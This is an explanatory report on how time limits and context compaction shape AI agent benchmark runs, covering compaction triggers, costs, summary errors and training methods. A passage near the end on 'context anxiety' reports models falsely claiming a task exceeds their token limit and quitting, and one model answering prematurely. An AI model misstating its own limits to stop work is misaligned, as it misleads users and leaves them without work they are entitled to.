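Benchmarks for agents also need time limits, since an attempt might otherwise never end. Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench* describes a widely used benchmark of command-line tasks, each with an instruction, a container to work in and a script that tests the result. Slow agents can fail these tasks just by running out of time.

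Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) compares six memory and processor settings on Terminal-Bench 2.0, using the same Claude model and harness throughout. The strictest setting stopped a container as soon as it exceeded the resources specified for the task, and the loosest had no cap. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no cap than under the strictest setting, and infrastructure failures fell from 5.8% to 0.5%.

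Raising resources to as much as three times the specified amount mainly prevented crashes, and changes in scores stayed within the noise. Most of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond three times, success rose by almost 4 points while infrastructure failures fell by only 1.6 points. The extra resources let agents succeed with approaches that needed a lot of memory, such as installing large software packages.

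Longer time limits could plausibly have the same two effects. A little more time would rescue attempts that stalled briefly, and a lot more would allow slower strategies to work. Anthropic did not test this, but it observed that time limits begin to matter in some configurations. Its engineers also noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because the model's servers responded more slowly when they were busy, but they did not measure the effect. In the example above, raising model time from 10 to 15 seconds per step would cut the steps in an hour from 240 to 180. Under a tight time limit, that could lower a score even if the model and harness stayed the same.

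Terminal-Bench used Anthropic's method to choose the limits for version 4.0. Its maintainers ran the tasks with plenty of spare time, memory and processing power, then looked for settings that would not affect the scores. They gave every task eight hours, enough for 1,920 steps at 15 seconds each. The maintainers report fewer timeouts and errors than in version 3.0, and frontier models now rarely or never run out of time. But the maintainers also fixed 19 tasks and removed 8, so the longer limit may not explain the whole improvement. They treat changes to an agent's resources as a reason to rerun the benchmark instead of comparing new scores with old ones.

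Even an eight-hour limit was too short for some attempts by Claude Sonnet 5. The model used 21.6 billion tokens across its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5, and the time it took varied widely. A shorter limit would probably lower Sonnet 5's score more than Opus 5's.

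## How compaction lets a run outlast the context window

A full context window used to end a run. Providers reject any request larger than the window, so a harness that could not shorten the history could not continue. With compaction, the harness replaces most of the history with a summary, which leaves the window mostly empty. The run can then continue until something else stops it.

### What fills the window

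Anthropic's *Explore the context window* shows how the history grows in an invented Claude Code session where a user reports a login bug. The window holds about 7,900 tokens before the user types anything, mostly Claude Code's own instructions and the project's conventions. Reading four files adds 6,900 tokens, and the test output adds 1,200. By the time the agent reports the fix, the history has reached about 19,700 tokens, including 45 from the user's request.

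That is only a tenth of a 200,000-token window, but a long session can fill the rest. According to Docker's *Managing Context & Compaction*, the session then stalls if nothing intervenes. In *CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026), a run without compaction ends when it has used up its context.

### Compaction step by step

Li and colleagues write the process as formulas, given here in words. The history after step *t* is

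history = (instructions, request, step 1, …, step *t*)

Each step contains the model's output and the tool results that followed, so compaction never separates a tool call from its result.

1. **Trigger.** After each step, the harness checks how much room remains. It compacts when

   window size − length of history < reserve

Li and colleagues used context windows of 64,000 and 80,000 tokens, with a reserve of 10,240. They limited each response to the size of the reserve, so a response of maximum length still fits until the trigger fires.

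2. **Summarizing call.** The harness adds an instruction to the end of the history and calls the model, which writes a summary. The instruction asks for the original goal, completed actions, important observations, unresolved errors, the current state and plausible next steps.

3. **Rebuilt context.** The harness then puts together a new, shorter history:

   new history = instructions + summary + (step *t* − *k* + 1, …, step *t*)

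   The last *k* steps stay word for word. Li and colleagues keep two, or fewer if two would not fit.

4. **Next window.** The agent continues from the new history, which grows until the trigger fires again.

The third formula does not include the user's original request. Only the parts that the summary repeats remain, which is why the instruction is to state the goal first.

Li and colleagues allow three compactions per run, so a full window can still end a run, but only after the run has filled four windows. As OpenAI describes it, Codex has no such cap and compacts whenever its window is nearly full until the task is complete.

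A large tool result can also exceed the reserve, since its size isn't known in advance. For this case, Docker's harness has a fallback that compacts the context after a request turns out to be too long.

*Automatic context compaction* (Navid, 2025) gives a small example in which Claude handled five customer support tickets with the compaction trigger set deliberately low, at 5,000 tokens. By the seventh step the prompt had grown from 1,732 tokens to just over 5,000, and the harness compacted it into a summary. The summary listed the two finished tickets, the teams available and what to do next, and noted that the help database had no category for shipping. It left out the help articles and the agent's draft replies. The next prompt was 2,087 tokens long.

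With two compactions, the agent read 69,095 input tokens in total, compared with 109,269 in a run without compaction. The saving is approximate because the tickets differed between runs. Both runs took 17 working steps, but Navid's code also counted the two summarizing calls, which brought the compacted run to 19. A harness that counts this way uses part of its step cap on summaries.

Harnesses differ in what they restore to the context besides the summary. According to Anthropic, Claude Code reloads most of its start-up content and re-reads the most recently modified files, up to five. If a file is longer than 5,000 tokens, the agent gets only its path. Rules that apply to particular folders are dropped until the agent accesses a matching file again. In Anthropic's example session, compaction shrinks the history from about 22,200 tokens to 9,100, of which 7,400 are reloaded start-up content.

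UK AISI's *Compaction* explains that in the institute's evaluation software, compaction changes only what the model sees, and the agent keeps the full history. Evaluators can therefore still read what happened in the first context window of a run that filled several.

### When harnesses compact

The table lists the triggers given in the companies' documentation. Developers use the Claude API to call Anthropic's models from their own programs.

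| Harness or service | Default trigger | What users can change | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Near the limit, depending on model and configuration | Users can set an earlier trigger | Anthropic |
| Claude API, automatic compaction | 150,000 input tokens | Any number from 50,000 | Anthropic |
| Codex | Depends on the model | Any number of tokens | OpenAI |
| Docker Agent | 90% of the window | Any fraction, or no compaction | Docker |

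The Claude API figures come from Anthropic's *Compaction*, as of May 2026. For Codex, OpenAI's *Configuration Reference* lists the setting but not the defaults. OpenAI's *Sample Configuration* shows an example limit, not a recommended one, of 64,000 tokens for a 128,000-token window.

Claude Code's trigger is less certain. An unofficial June 2026 copy of Anthropic's list of environment variables gives approximately 95% of capacity and states that higher values have no effect, so users could make Claude Code compact earlier but not later. Some blogs report that Anthropic has lowered the trigger without announcing it. Morph's *Claude Code Context Window*, for example, gives 64–75% for current versions, but that figure is unconfirmed and conflicts with the June copy. By November 2026, Anthropic's documentation gave separate thresholds for different models, so a single percentage is probably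 wrong for some of them.

Anthropic and others have recorded several related changes:

- In March 2026, Claude Code Digest (2026) reported a new setting that makes Claude Code treat a million-token window as a smaller one, such as 200,000 tokens, when it decides whether to compact.
- In August, Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.221* (2026) listed a command-line option for controlling automatic compaction.
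- On October 30, according to Anthropic's changelog, idle compaction came to VS Code and the Claude desktop app. If a user leaves a conversation of 200,000 tokens or more idle, Claude Code writes a summary, and uses it for the next message if the provider's cache has expired.

Trigger percentages are therefore easy to misread, because they apply to the window Claude Code assumes, which can be smaller than the model's real one. With the March setting at 200,000 tokens and a 95% trigger, Claude Code would compact at 190,000 tokens, or 19% of the model's real window.

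A harness can also compact too early because it overcounts the tokens in the history. Anthropic's *Context editing* warns that one of the company's developer kits can do this when the model uses tools that run on Anthropic's servers, such as web search. In the document's example, the kit counts 334,400 tokens when the real history might be only 63,000.

### How long a window lasts and what it costs

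The example from the section on caps started at 20,000 tokens and grew by 1,500 a step. Suppose the window is 200,000 tokens and the harness compacts at 90%, or 180,000. The length of each window is then

steps per window = (trigger − starting length) / growth per step

The first window lasts about 107 steps. If the instructions, summary and retained steps total 30,000 tokens, each later window lasts 100 steps, or about 25 minutes at 15 seconds a step. If earlier runs in the same session have left 100,000 tokens in the window, the harness compacts after 53 steps.

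In each later window, the model reads 100 × 30,000 + 1,500 × (100 × 99)/2, or about 10.4 million tokens, and the summarizing call adds 180,000. The table compares this with a hypothetical window that never fills.

| Steps | Tokens read without compaction | Compactions | Tokens read with compaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.4 million | 0 | 9.4 million |
| 200 | 33.9 million | 1 | 20.0 million |
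| 500 | 197.1 million | 4 | 51.8 million |
| 1,000 | 769.3 million | 9 | 104.9 million |

Going from 500 steps to 1,000 nearly quadruples the tokens read without compaction, but only doubles them with it. After the first compaction, the average prompt stays the same length from one window to the next, so each additional step adds about 106,000 tokens on average.

Compaction therefore also lengthens runs limited by a token budget. With the same model, a budget of 50 million tokens, the largest in AISI's hacking tests, would allow 245 steps without compaction and 488 with it.

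Compaction breaks the prompt cache because the new prompt no longer begins with the same text, but the savings soon cover the added cost. At the prices used earlier ($3.00 per million input tokens, $0.30 if cached), the input to the summarizing call costs about $0.06, and the first prompt of the new window costs about $0.09. Every later prompt is 150,000 tokens shorter than it would have been. Not counting output tokens, the run is cheaper overall by the third step.

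Docker describes the summarizing call as the most expensive in a session and recommends a smaller model for it. With caching, the smaller model can cost more because it has no cached copy of the history. Even at a third of the original model's price, it would read 180,000 tokens at $1.00 per million for $0.18, three times the cost of the original model's cached read. If the smaller model also has a smaller window, Docker's harness compacts earlier so that the history fits.

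An earlier trigger makes each step cheaper. Compacting at 100,000 tokens instead of 180,000 would cut the average prompt in later windows from about 105,000 tokens to 65,000. But each window would last only 47 steps, so the model would write about twice as many summaries, and each one may lose information. Navid suggests triggers of 5,000 to 20,000 tokens for a series of independent items such as tickets, 50,000 to 100,000 for work with a few distinct phases, and 100,000 to 150,000 for tasks that depend heavily on earlier details. The trigger also has to be well above the length of the rebuilt context, or the summary would set off another compaction.

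### Other ways to make room

An agent rarely needs the full text of a file it read 80 steps ago, and it can read the file again if it does. The Claude API can delete old tool results like this automatically. By default, it starts when the context reaches 100,000 tokens, keeps the three most recent results and replaces each of the others with a short placeholder. The model still sees that it made the calls.

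Clearing old tool results can make a context window last much longer. Suppose tool results make up 1,000 of the 1,500 tokens that each step adds, and the harness keeps only the three most recent results. The history then grows by about 500 tokens a step, and the first window lasts 314 steps instead of 107. The window still fills up eventually, because the model's own text and tool calls remain.

Deletion doesn't require a summarizing call, but it also invalidates the cache. If the API deletes 40,000 tokens from the start of a 100,000-token history, the provider has to process most of the remaining 60,000 again at full price. That step costs about $0.15 more, and each later step costs $0.012 less, so the deletion pays off after about 13 steps. Deleting only 5,000 tokens would take 170 steps to pay off. Anthropic therefore lets developers set a minimum amount to delete each time.

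A harness can also truncate a tool result before the model sees it. Docker's harness has an optional limit that keeps the beginning and end of a long output and cuts the middle, on the grounds that the ends are usually the most informative. Codex's sample configuration shows a limit of 12,000 tokens. Truncation suits build logs better than source files, where the important line could be anywhere.

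Docker also offers a cruder setting that drops the oldest messages but keeps all of the user's. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Slipstream* that rules like this are brittle in long tasks because a seemingly incidental detail can matter much later.

A subagent has its own context window, so the files it reads don't enter the main history. In Anthropic's illustrated session, a subagent reads 6,100 tokens of files and returns a 420-token answer to the main agent.

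Most recent Claude models support a million-token context window. Under the same assumptions as before, a run can take about 587 steps in that window before a 90% trigger fires. It loses no detail to summaries in that time, but the model reads about 270 million tokens, which cost about $83 with caching. With a 200,000-token window and five compactions, the model would read about 60 million tokens over the same 587 steps, which would cost about $21 with caching.

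Models also tend to do worse as their context gets longer, even when it contains everything they need. Chen and colleagues cite earlier studies that found accuracy drops of 14% to 85%. Users of large windows therefore have a reason to compact long before the limit, and Claude Code's setting allows that.

### Training a model to compact

Early compaction relied on a model's general ability to summarize. In November 2025, OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* described a new coding model as the company's first to be "natively trained" to work across several context windows. OpenAI did not explain the training method in the announcement.

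Li and colleagues describe one way to train a model to write summaries using reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model attempts many tasks, and the outputs that led to success become more likely. They reward each summary, like the model's other outputs, according to whether the finished task was correct. They do not score the summary separately, because it is hard to say in advance which details the agent will need.

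Compaction complicates this training in three ways:

- Summaries are much shorter than the work between them. Li and colleagues give every token equal weight, since averaging over segments would make runs with more compactions count for more.
- The reward arrives at the end of the run. If the training software handled each window separately, a summary written early in the run would get as much credit as one written just before the end. Li and colleagues multiply the credit for each segment by (γλ)^*N*, where γλ is a number slightly below 1 and *N* is how many tokens the model generated in later segments. With γλ = 0.9999 and *N* = 10,000, for example, the credit falls to 37%.
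- Runs vary more in length, because some compact several times and others never do. Some training methods compare a group of attempts at the same task and have to wait for the slowest. Li and colleagues use a method that needs only one attempt per task.

This training raised success on two coding benchmarks, and its developers used it in building the open model GLM-5.2.

In its announcement, OpenAI reported that GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max had worked on tasks for more than 24 hours in internal evaluations. It added that the model would keep fixing test failures and "ultimately deliver a successful result". The announcement does not give the number of runs that lasted this long, how many of them failed or how much of the time the agent spent waiting for tools.

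The number of compactions in a 24-hour run depends heavily on how long the agent spends waiting. At 15 seconds a step, 24 hours is 5,760 steps, which in the example above would require 57 compactions. An agent that made one edit before each of 48 half-hour tests would also run for more than 24 hours, but it would take fewer than 100 steps and might never fill its first window. The first run would be strong evidence that the model can work through repeated compaction, whereas the second would be evidence only of a long timeout.

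The failure rate matters because a stuck agent can also run for a long time, like the agents that spent all 80 steps on a permanent obstacle. The meaning of the claim that the model works over "millions of tokens" in a single task depends on which tokens OpenAI counts. If the count includes text that the model rereads at every step, the example run passes two million tokens after 41 steps, while its context still fits well within one window.

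The benchmark results in the announcement don't settle the question either, because OpenAI tested the new model with compaction on and at a higher reasoning setting than the older model, and published no results for the new model with compaction off. The 24-hour figure is best read as the length some runs reached. It doesn't show how much of that length came from the training, the harness or the tasks.

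### The pause for the summary

In most harnesses the agent does nothing while the model writes the summary. Chen and colleagues tested two open models on coding and web research tasks, compacting often and at several thresholds, and found that compaction took 26–44% of the total time. In the example above, a two-minute summary after every 25 minutes of work would take only about 7%.

Time spent on compaction counts towards a run's elapsed time. If compaction takes 30% of a one-hour run, the agent works for 42 minutes. Compaction can therefore make runs look longer even when the agent does no more work.

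Chen and colleagues' system, Slipstream, removes most of this wait. When the trigger fires, one model writes the summary while the agent continues from the full history. While the summary was being written, the agent completed an average of 3.7 steps on coding tasks and 2.1 on web research. A 90% trigger leaves 20,000 tokens free, and 3.7 steps at 1,500 tokens each need less than 6,000. Slipstream cut total time by up to 39.7% compared with ordinary compaction.

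The overlap also lets Slipstream check the summary. After an ordinary compaction, everything the agent does follows from the summary, so its behaviour looks consistent with the summary even when the summary is wrong. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the task was to remove calls to a function from one file and leave another file alone. The summary turned this into an instruction to remove the function everywhere, and the agent broke the code. In Slipstream, the agent takes its next steps without having seen the summary, so a separate judge model can compare those steps with it. The judge checks whether the summary preserves what the agent was about to do and contains the facts the agent went on to use.

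If the summary passes, the harness switches to it and adds the steps the agent has just completed. If it fails, Slipstream revises the summary using the judge's diagnosis before switching. The method depends on mistakes showing up quickly. On web research tasks, 97% of them first affected the agent's behaviour at the next step. On coding tasks, 60% did so at the next step and 88% within three steps, so the judge would miss some of the rest. Running the judge as well as the summarizer takes more compute.

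Some commercial services already let developers avoid the wait. According to Anthropic's *Compaction overview*, a program that requests a summary itself can let the agent keep working and swap the summary in when it arrives. If the developer leaves the timing to the API, the API writes the summary inside the request that reached the threshold, and the run waits.

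## What compaction does to success and to run length

After a compaction, the agent has only what the summary kept. If a fact is missing, the agent may spend extra steps finding it again, and if a fact is wrong, the agent may stop at a wrong answer. Compaction can therefore lengthen or shorten a run for reasons unrelated to the size of the context window.

### One compaction, twelve summarizers

*CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how often an agent finishes a task after a single compaction. The team is different from the one behind Slipstream. The 200 tasks are 79 web searches for obscure facts, 96 coding tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 25 workspace tasks, which involve files and office tools. Claude Opus 4.8 worked on the search and coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 in Codex worked on the workspace tasks. The team kept only tasks that the agent had solved in all three attempts,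 with runs of at least eight steps.

For each task, one successful run was cut after 25%, 50% or 75% of its steps. Twelve models then each condensed the history before the cut to 10% of its length. The agent continued from the cut with the original request, one of these summaries and the files as they stood at that point. It could take only as many further steps as the original run had needed. The agent made three attempts with each summary.

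Compacting the history to a tenth of its length is realistic. In Anthropic's login-bug session from the previous section, compaction left roughly 12% of the history, not counting start-up content.

The agent finished 56.7% of the tasks on average. Its success rate ranged from 46.0% with summaries by Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro to 68.5% with summaries by Claude Opus 5. By task type, the averages work out to about 74% for coding, 43% for search and 32% for workspace tasks.

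### Why later cuts hurt search and helped coding

Success in search fell from 52.9% at the earliest cut to 34.6% at the latest, while success in coding rose from 64.0% to 86.1%. To investigate this, Chen and colleagues ran controls in which the agent got the request and the remaining steps but no history or summary. For coding they ran two versions, one with the original files and one with the files as the agent had left them at the cut.

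| Success rate | Cut at 25% | Cut at 50% | Cut at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, no history | 26.9% | 15.4% | 7.4% |
| Search, with summary | 52.9% | 42.6% | 34.6% |
| Coding, no history, original files | 48.5% | 35.5% | 15.6% |
| Coding, no history, files from the cut | 66.7% | 58.1% | 71.9% |
| Coding, with summary | 64.0% | 72.7% | 86.1% |

An agent keeps what it learns from a search only in its history. After a late cut, it has more to relearn and fewer steps left, so without a history it solved only 2 of 27 tasks. A summary added 26 to 27 points at every cut, even though the average history grew from 8,200 tokens at the earliest cut to 29,300 at the latest.

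A coding agent leaves part of its progress in the files. At the latest cut, an agent with no history solved 15.6% of the tasks when it started from the original files and 71.9% when it started from the edited ones. By then, 88% of the original runs had edited a file, compared with 30% at the earliest cut. Many tasks were nearly finished, and 41% of the successful attempts after a late cut took at most two more steps.

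At the earliest cut, the summary made no measurable difference to coding, since the gap between 64.0% and 66.7% is less than one task out of 33. The groups are all small, and each task was cut at only one point, so each column also covers different tasks.

### Summaries and deletion

The no-history control is the harshest form of deletion, and summaries clearly beat it in search and in the later coding cuts. This comparison is weaker evidence about the Claude API's milder deletion of old tool results, which would probably perform somewhere between the two, depending on how much the agent writes down. In one of the search runs, the agent wrote no comments in its first ten steps, so clearing the old results would have left little except a list of queries. Clearing results would probably hurt a coding agent less, since it can usually reopen the file.

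Deletion has one clear advantage. The harness removes text without rewriting it, so it can't turn a guess into a fact.

A harness can also summarize the history and keep the original. Devoto, Vem and colleagues (2026), in *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context*, tested NVIDIA's NOOA harness, which lets the model replace part of its history with a summary. The harness archives the replaced text, and the model can request it later. GPT-6.1 Sol went back to the archive after 19% of its compactions, Kimi K3 after 7% and DeepSeek V4 Pro after 3%. With an archive, the agent may recover a missing fact with one request instead of repeating a search.

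GPT-6.1 Sol also did much better when it managed its own history. With a 32,000-token window, it answered 56% of a set of questions about US government finances, compared with 21% when the harness automatically summarized the history once the window was 80% full. Other models gained less, and Claude Opus 5.5 did worse managing its own history than with automatic compaction, except when the window was large.

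### How a bad summary changes the length of a run

In CompAct-Bench, more than 90% of the failed attempts in each type of task used up all their steps. Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol compare the summaries with the original histories and label the errors, then separately label what the agent did next. People checked a subset of the labels. The agent repeated finished work in 55% of the failed attempts, and the rate was 18 percentage points higher when a summary had left out an important fact than in other failed attempts.

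One search task shows how this happens. The agent had taken seven steps, and the original run needed three more. The answer, "Seeker 1", had already appeared twice in the search results, next to pages the agent had recognized as spam. Nine of the twelve summaries left the name out, and the other three mentioned it only as spam. None of the attempts searched for the name. They repeated general searches until the three steps ran out, in some cases just as the real source turned up.

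Distorted facts tend to have the opposite effect. In another task, the agent had to name a girls' school that merged with a boys' school in the 1990s to form a school with a Latin name. Just before the cut, it found Emmanuel College in Australia, which had formed from such a merger. But "Emmanuel" is Hebrew. In the original run, the agent kept looking and answered correctly after 31 more steps. One summary listed the college under the heading "Answer Identified", and the agent submitted the wrong school two steps later.

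An accurate summary can also shorten a run. One task asked for a physical therapist who had spoken at a particular conference. The original run took 140 steps after the cut, partly because the agent found an archived list of speakers that ruled out its first candidates. With summaries from eleven of the twelve models, the agent mostly stopped after 29 to 70 steps and named someone else. The summaries were accurate, but they did not include an instruction to check a plausible answer against the list of speakers.

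The labels fit these examples only weakly. A summary that presented a guess as settled fact came before 57% of the failures that ended early and 46% of those that ran out of steps. Most failures of both kinds followed a summary with at least one error.

Good summaries shorten runs too. In the longest search task, which had a history of about 700,000 characters, the original run took 49 more steps. GPT-5.6 Sol's summary highlighted a search result that the agent had never opened, and the agent finished in three steps. Run length alone does not distinguish this run from the one that ended with the wrong school.

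### What a looser step limit might change

The step limit in CompAct-Bench equals the length of one earlier run, so an agent could fail without having lost any information, because repeating the rest of a task with its full history would sometimes take a few more steps than the first time. The controls do not include this case, so it's unclear how much of the drop to 56.7% comes from the summaries and how much from the limit. When the cut came late in a coding task, 86.1% of attempts with a summary succeeded, so the limit alone can account for at most 14 points there.

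The limit also makes compaction appear to shorten runs. Successful search attempts used a median of 55% of the steps that the original run had taken after the cut. That median leaves out slower attempts, because any attempt that needed more steps than the original counted as a failure. A time limit censors run lengths in the same way.

Chen and colleagues argue that the limit alone can't explain the results, because search tasks with more steps left were not significantly more successful than others cut at the same point. But this compares different tasks, and a task got more steps only because its original run had needed them. Giving the same task a higher limit would be a better test.

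About 40% of all attempts ran out of steps. If a higher limit allowed half of these to finish, average success would rise to about 77%. If a coding run originally took 20 steps, and a compaction after step 10 loses findings that take three steps to recover, the new run needs 23 steps. The benchmark stops it at step 20 and counts it as a failure, while an ordinary harness with a cap of 250 would let it succeed with 15% more steps.

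The other half would either submit a wrong answer or keep working until they reached the higher cap. Wrong answers would probably make up a larger share of the failures, because agents would have more time to reach one. Early endings made up 21% of search failures at the earliest cut, where the most steps remained, and at most 4% at the later cuts.

### Switching compaction on and off

Li and colleagues tested CompactionRL, the training method described in the previous section, with a looser limit of 250 steps per run. They ran two open models on 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The table shows each model before training and after reinforcement learning without compaction.

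| Model and training | SWE-bench, compaction off | SWE-bench, compaction on | Terminal-Bench, compaction off | Terminal-Bench, compaction on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash, before training | 47.3% | 50.5% | 14.6% | 13.5% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, trained without compaction | 52.5% | 48.2% | 16.9% | 12.4% |
| GLM-4.5-Air, before training | 57.8% | 59.8% | 18.0% | 21.3% |
| GLM-4.5-Air, trained without compaction | 58.3% | 62.5% | 20.2% | 23.6% |

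Compaction helped in five of the eight comparisons, and all three losses were with GLM-4.7-Flash. Before training, that model lost about one point on Terminal-Bench, which is within the variation between runs. After training without compaction, it lost more than four points on both benchmarks. By then it had learned to work within one window and had no practice in continuing from a summary. That can't be the whole explanation, because the larger model had the same kind of training and still gained from compaction. In some runs, the agent may have already fixed the bug by the time the window filled, then broken its own fix after compaction. The SWE-bench drop is about nine tasks out of 200, so some of it may be chance.

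The choice of summarizer mattered more than whether compaction was on. Li and colleagues kept GLM-4.7-Flash as the working agent and varied the model that wrote the summaries. Success on SWE-bench was 49.0% with the weakest summarizer, 50.5% when the agent wrote its own summaries and 55.5% with the strongest. Runs with the weakest summarizer also had about 11% more compactions than runs with the strongest, probably because the agent repeated more work and refilled its context window.

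Training with compaction raised GLM-4.5-Air's score on SWE-bench to 66.4%. The trained model made fewer tool calls and compacted less often than before training, so longer runs do not explain the gain. Training without compaction produced the fewest tool calls, perhaps because a model trained under a fixed context window learns to keep its runs short.

Li and colleagues also describe a bad summary that lengthened a run. The summary presented an old database failure as the current state of the tests, although a later test run had passed. The agent kept debugging a problem that no longer existed, and failed the task.

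Compaction looks much less harmful in these results than in CompAct-Bench. Before training, GLM-4.5-Air solved 59.8% of the SWE-bench tasks with an 80,000-token window and compaction, and 59.5% with a 160,000-token window and no compaction. The looser step limit probably explains part of the difference. Li and colleagues' harness keeps the two most recent steps word for word, but that probably doesn't explain it, because removing them lowered the trained model's score by only 0.4 points. The measurements also differ, because these solve rates include runs that never filled the window.

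### Giving credit to a single summary

If an agent compacts three times and then fails, the final result doesn't show which summary was at fault. *RECAP* (Jiang, Brbic and Moor, 2026) proposes judging each summary by what the agent does next, on the principle that an agent should behave after a compaction as it would have with the full history.

During training, the software still has the full history. The agent continues from the summary, and the software then works out how likely the model would have been to produce the same tokens if it had seen everything. This gives two training signals:

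- **For the summary:** the software adds up the differences between the model's predictions with the summary and with the full history, for every token the agent generates until the next compaction. The larger the total, the lower the summary's reward.
- **For the steps that follow:** each token gets the credit

  log(probability with the full history / probability with the summary)

If a token has a probability of 0.6 with the full history and 0.3 with the summary, its credit is about +0.69, and training makes the token more likely. If the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.3, the credit is about −1.10. Computing the credit requires no extra runs. Matching the full-history behavior helps only when that behavior is good, so RECAP also keeps the usual reward for finishing the task.

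Jiang and colleagues tested this on Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, with a 32,000-token window and up to three compactions. The table compares training on the final result alone with training that adds one or both signals.

| Training | Search success | Search tool calls | Coding success | Coding tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final result only | 58.2% | 23.4 | 46.8% | 158.9 |
| With the summary signal | 56.7% | 23.5 | 47.9% | 180.3 |
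| With the signal for later steps | 60.3% | 21.2 | 47.1% | 142.3 |
| With both | 62.8% | 19.9 | 51.1% | 145.6 |

The two signals work best together. In the coding columns, run length and success are only loosely connected. With the same harness and starting model, the agent made 27% more tool calls with only the summary signal than with only the other signal, but its success rate was less than one point higher.

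### Why losses from several compactions don't multiply

The 68.5% figure is probably not the chance of surviving one compaction. If it were, very long runs would almost never succeed. The 1,000-step run in the previous section needed nine compactions, and its chance of surviving all nine would have been about 3% (0.685⁹).

One problem is that 68.5% is the rate of finishing the whole task after one compaction, under a strict step limit. An agent that compacts again only has to keep making progress between compactions, and it can recover a lost fact in the next window.

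Failures are also not independent. The summaries of the four best models all failed on 15.2% of the search tasks, compared with about 4% if their failures had been independent. Some tasks are apparently hard for any model to summarize. In the extreme case, if 68.5% of tasks succeeded after any number of compactions and the rest always failed after the first, the success rate would be 68.5% after either one compaction or nine.

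The rate also depends on the task and on when compaction happens. With Claude Opus 5's summaries, the agent finished 90.6% of the coding tasks cut at 75%, but only 55.6% of the search tasks cut at the same point. An agent that compacts just after saving its work to files should lose less than one that compacts in the middle of a search.

Long runs may still do no better than the 3% estimate. Later summaries condense earlier ones, so an error in the first can persist in all the rest. CompAct-Bench can't measure this because each run has only one compaction and the tasks are short enough that the agent solved them without compaction. The complete coding runs averaged only 8,800 tokens.

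Two experiments varied how many compactions an agent could make. Li and colleagues' trained model solved 59.1% of the SWE-bench tasks when allowed no compactions, 65.3% when allowed one and 66.4% when allowed up to three. Jiang and colleagues gave agents a total of 128,000 tokens, split into two, four or eight windows. Their trained agent's search success rate stayed between 60% and 63% in all three settings. Eight windows allow up to seven compactions, and if each had multiplied success by 0.685, seven would have cut the rate to well under 10%.

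Both results come from models trained to work with compaction. In Jiang and colleagues' test, a model trained with a 128,000-token window and no compaction performed considerably worse as the windows got shorter.

### Winding up before the window is full

A model may also end a run early because its context window is filling up, even when there is room to continue or the harness could compact. People sometimes call this "context anxiety", a metaphor that researchers use for more than one pattern in a model's output.

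Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) use it in *Lost in Context* for models that claim a task exceeds their token limit when it doesn't. They gave six models 270 versions of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs that takes up to 4,095 moves with 12 disks. All the solutions fit within the models' token limits. A panel of language models searched the reasoning for statements such as "beyond my context window".

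Such a claim accompanied 73% of failures for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 66% for DeepSeek R1, but only 11% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Asked afterwards how many tokens an answer had taken, models that had made these claims guessed 24% too high on average, and the others 19% too low. Igbinedion and colleagues infer that overestimating the tokens needed leads models to give up. But the guesses came after the answers, so they are weak evidence about what caused the models to stop. Further training on successful solutions without such claims cut the problem by more than half, which suggests that some of these models could have solved more of the puzzles.

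These were single answers without tools, from models that are now old. Devoto and colleagues provide more direct evidence about agents. Their harness warned the model when its window was nearly full, and the model could then compact its history and continue. With a 64,000-token window, GPT-6.1 Sol, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro mostly compacted. Claude Opus 5.5 mostly answered instead, and compacted in only 4% of tasks across all window sizes. It may have had enough information to answer in some of these cases, but with small windows it scored lower than with automatic compaction, so some of the early answers were probably premature.

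Devoto and colleagues use "context anxiety" differently, to mean that a model compacts long before it needs to. They initially told the models to consider compacting only at 85% of the window. Without that instruction, Kimi K3's median first compaction in a 128,000-token window moved from about 84% to 29%, and Claude Opus 5.5 started at 16%. With windows of 128,000 tokens or more, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro then scored about 8 points lower than with automatic compaction. The other two models showed no comparable loss. Kimi K3's training penalized overly long runs, which Devoto and colleagues suggest may have taught it to save tokens even when it had plenty.

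Whether a model finishes early therefore depends partly on whether the harness sends a warning about compaction. A model that receives one may answer at once, and the log will show a completed run, as it does when an agent rushes to finish under a step cap.

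## Devices that restart an agent or keep it from stopping

When an agent stops too early, the user can type "keep going". OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex* gives that message as an example of what people type when a task needs a goal, a feature that sends Codex back to work automatically. Other devices also keep the work going, either by continuing the existing session or by starting a new agent with an empty context window.

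| Device | What triggers it | What the agent receives | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence prompt | Nothing, since it is there from the start | An instruction to continue until a stated result | The model's final reply |
| Stop hook in Claude Code | The agent's final reply | The reason it can't stop yet | The check passes, or the hook has blocked eight times in a row with no tool call |
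| Goal in Claude Code | The agent's final reply | A second model's reason for continuing | The condition holds or is impossible, an error needs the user's attention, or the user clears the goal |
| Goal in Codex | An idle session with an unfinished goal | A prompt that restates the goal | The agent marks the goal complete, the budget runs out, or the user pauses or clears it |
| Scheduled wake-up | The clock | The same prompt in the same session | The user or agent cancels it, or it expires |
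| "Ralph" loop | The agent exits | The same prompt in an empty context | Whatever tests the script contains |
| Planner | An unfinished task on a list | One task, plus files from earlier sessions | The list is empty |

### Prompts and stop hooks

OpenAI's *Follow a goal* offers a template that asks Codex to complete an objective "without stopping until" a verifiable end state. Wording like this affects only what the model does, so an ordinary harness still ends the run if the model produces a final reply. In some harnesses, compaction can also drop the instruction. Claude Code users can make up for this with a hook, a command that the harness runs automatically at a set point. Anthropic's *Automate actions with hooks* shows one that puts a reminder back into the context after every compaction.

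A stop hook runs each time the agent finishes responding. Suppose the agent edits some code and says the job is done. The hook runs the tests, two of them fail, and the harness sends the agent the reason it can't stop. The agent fixes the code and replies again. This time the tests pass, and the hook lets the run end.

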